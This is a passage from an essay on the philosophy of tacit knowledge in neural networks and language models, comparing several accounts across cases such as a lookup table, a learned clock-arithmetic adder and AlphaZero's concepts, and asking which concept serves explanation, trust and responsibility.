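If each step has a confidence of 0.997, a path of 10 steps scores 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 0.970 and a path of 40 steps scores 0.997⁴⁰ ≈ 0.887. The memory therefore ranks shorter paths higher, although nobody gave it a rule to do so. If it repairs every collision, every step scores 1, so all paths tie and the memory sorts them roughly alphabetically.

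The preference changed the rankings when the researchers traced 25.5 million paths of teachers and students leading to 64 winners of the Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics. Leibniz ranked second with the preference and twentieth without it.

The preference is probably not regime-bound. An engineer could leave the collisions unrepaired, print the length of each path next to its confidence, and see that longer paths tend to score lower. That would make the preference contingently tacit by the paper's own definition. The paper also treats as contingently tacit the pattern that the records contain 5.3 paths per person before Leibniz and 53.4 after him, which the researchers found by counting paths. This weakens the objection that the engineer's printout contains only numbers and that the engineer has to supply the generalisation.

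The same doubt applies to any network whose activations an engineer can record while it runs. The paper uses AlphaGo's sense of who is winning only as an illustration of the regime-bound class, because it is an open question whether someone could state that sense in another way.

There is evidence that language models have something like the pianist's difficulty. The paper cites experiments in which models became less accurate at tasks such as recognising faces when they reasoned step by step, but did no worse, or even improved, at tasks such as spotting a logical inconsistency. Verbal thinking also makes people worse at tasks of the first kind. For example, witnesses who have described a face in words are worse at picking it out of a line-up afterwards. These results show that talking can interfere with a skill, but not that the skill is regime-bound, because an engineer might be able to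 read it from a model's activations while the model answers without reasoning aloud. The paper grants that the experiments were not designed to test its definition.

The definition specifies the queries, and so in effect the reader. It also separates information that nobody has yet asked for from information that may be impossible to ask for. But it defines only tacit *information*, and the paper leaves aside whether a memory can be a knower in Polanyi's sense. A bug in a payroll program that rounds everyone's wages down would be structurally tacit until somebody ran the right check. A definition of tacit knowledge would also need a requirement about truth or reliability.

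### Doing without the word

It may be simpler to stop using the term "tacit knowledge" for machines than to revise the concept this much. KMWorld's *Why Embodied Knowledge Matters and Why AI Doesn't Understand*, a magazine column, denies that a language model has tacit knowledge and says the model consists of "potential knowledge" instead. This potential lets the model produce surprising, useful and usually true statements, and the column traces it to the millions of people who wrote down their thoughts.

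The phrase suits a weight file quite well, since the file does nothing until a computer runs it. But many things have the potential to yield knowledge. A box of letter tiles can spell any short statement, true or false. The weights of a good language model differ from the tiles because they make some true statements much more likely than false ones. To explain how they do that, we have to ask again what guides the model's answers. The phrase fits a running model less well, because a chatbot that has just given the right answer has done more than have the potential to give it.

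Describing a network only by its mechanisms avoids the word "knowledge" altogether. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" mislead people when they apply them to language models in the same way as to one another. On his account, someone who asks a model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next, given how words occur in a large body of human text. He recommended that we often remind ourselves how these systems work.

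Some readers took Shanahan to mean that a language model is *nothing but* a predictor of words. He later clarified that he had not intended this and did not endorse it. In 2023 he and two colleagues had proposed describing a chatbot as playing a role, so that we can use ordinary words about the character without assuming they are literally true of the system. His later views therefore allow more use of these words than his first paper seemed to.

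The main drawback of speaking only about mechanisms is that different mechanisms can do the same job. If the Clock and the Pizza are two procedures for adding hours, we need a way to describe what they have in common, and "both networks know how to add" is short and easy to understand. "Both networks compute addition" is nearly as short and is a weaker claim. But "computes addition" also describes a lookup table, so we need to add a clause about mechanisms if we want to exclude the table.

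### Four cases

The table applies the proposals to four cases: a lookup table of every sum on the 113-hour clock, the network that learned to do those sums, the concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero, and a fact that a probe can detect in a language model but the model never produces. Most of the verdicts are inferences from the proposals, which were developed with other examples in mind.

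| Proposal | Lookup table | Clock-face adder | AlphaZero's concepts | Unproduced fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental knowledge | Yes, if right answers are enough | Yes | Yes | No, unless the model can confirm the fact |
| Ease of use | Answers explicit, rule not | Rule ready for sums only | Ready for choosing moves, not for explaining them | Barely usable |
| Practice as knower | The people who compiled and checked the table know the sums | The researchers can state the rule, so the practice knows it explicitly | The practice knew them only through the program, until grandmasters studied them | The researchers already knew the fact |
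| New queries | Answers explicit | Contingently tacit | Contingently tacit, if they guide play | Unclear, because it may not affect any answer |
| Mechanisms only | Stored answers | A circuit that adds angles | Activations that favour certain moves | Activations from which a probe can rank answers |

Anyone who defines knowledge by abilities will find it difficult to distinguish the lookup table from the adder. We would normally set someone a new sum to find out whether they can calculate or have only memorised answers, but the table already contains the answer to every sum. Only changing the inside of each system would reveal the difference. Yildirim and Paul could count the response to such changes among the relevant abilities, but their concept would then depend on mechanisms as much as Davies's does.

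The proposals disagree most about a fact that a probe can recover from a network but the network does not produce. The researchers had to know who makes the Volvo B58 to mark the probe's answers, so on Thalmann's view the fact was already part of the practice's knowledge. Kirsh's view is more useful here because it allows that a network can contain information that is nearly useless to it. The definition in terms of queries does not settle the case until someone shows that the information affects an answer, and the experiment on hidden facts did not show this.

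None of the four is a clear case of regime-bound knowledge. Researchers extracted the adder's rule while it continued to add, and AlphaZero played no worse after its concepts were extracted. A clear case would have to be a skill that a network loses whenever anyone reads it, by any method. This is much harder to show than a model performing badly while verbalizing.

### Which purpose does the concept serve?

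To *explain* what a network does, we need a concept that refers to causes. Saying that a network adds correctly because it has instrumental knowledge of addition explains little if that knowledge is just the ability to add correctly. It is like the explanation a student doctor gives in a play by Molière, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. A description of the circuit does better, and so does the claim that the network has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, because we can use either to predict what will happen if we alter the mechanism. Kirsh's concept can explain why a model uses a piece of information in one task and not in another.

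When people decide *whom to trust*, the mechanism often matters less than the record of success and the chance that somebody will catch a mistake. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system that proved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A program checked each proof, so nobody had to understand a proof to trust that it was valid. But experts still had to confirm that the formal version of a problem matched the original, and in some cases it didn't. Thalmann's concept is suited to decisions about trust because it includes the experts. Instrumental knowledge can also help, as long as the tests of ability resemble the questions people will actually ask.

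*Responsibility* depends on what somebody could have found out or done differently. Suppose a hospital buys a network that detects pneumonia partly from marks showing where an X-ray was taken. If a test on images from other hospitals would have exposed this, the hospital can't excuse itself by saying that nobody can read the weights. The idea of contingent tacitness helps here because it focuses on questions that people could have asked without changing the system. If no known test would have exposed the problem, the hospital has a better excuse, although it still chose to rely on something it couldn't check.

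Crediting the network with the knowledge is less helpful for this purpose, because nobody can hold the network to account. Thalmann's practice includes people who can be held to account, but it may include so many that each can blame another. An investigator would have to divide the practice up again and ask who chose the training images, who approved the system and who ignored the first complaints.

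People can use different concepts of knowledge for different purposes as long as they say which one they mean, but a company may have reasons not to say. It could advertise that its system knows what a tumour looks like, meaning that the system does well on tests. After a missed cancer, the company could say that the system is only an instrument and that the knowledge was always the doctor's.
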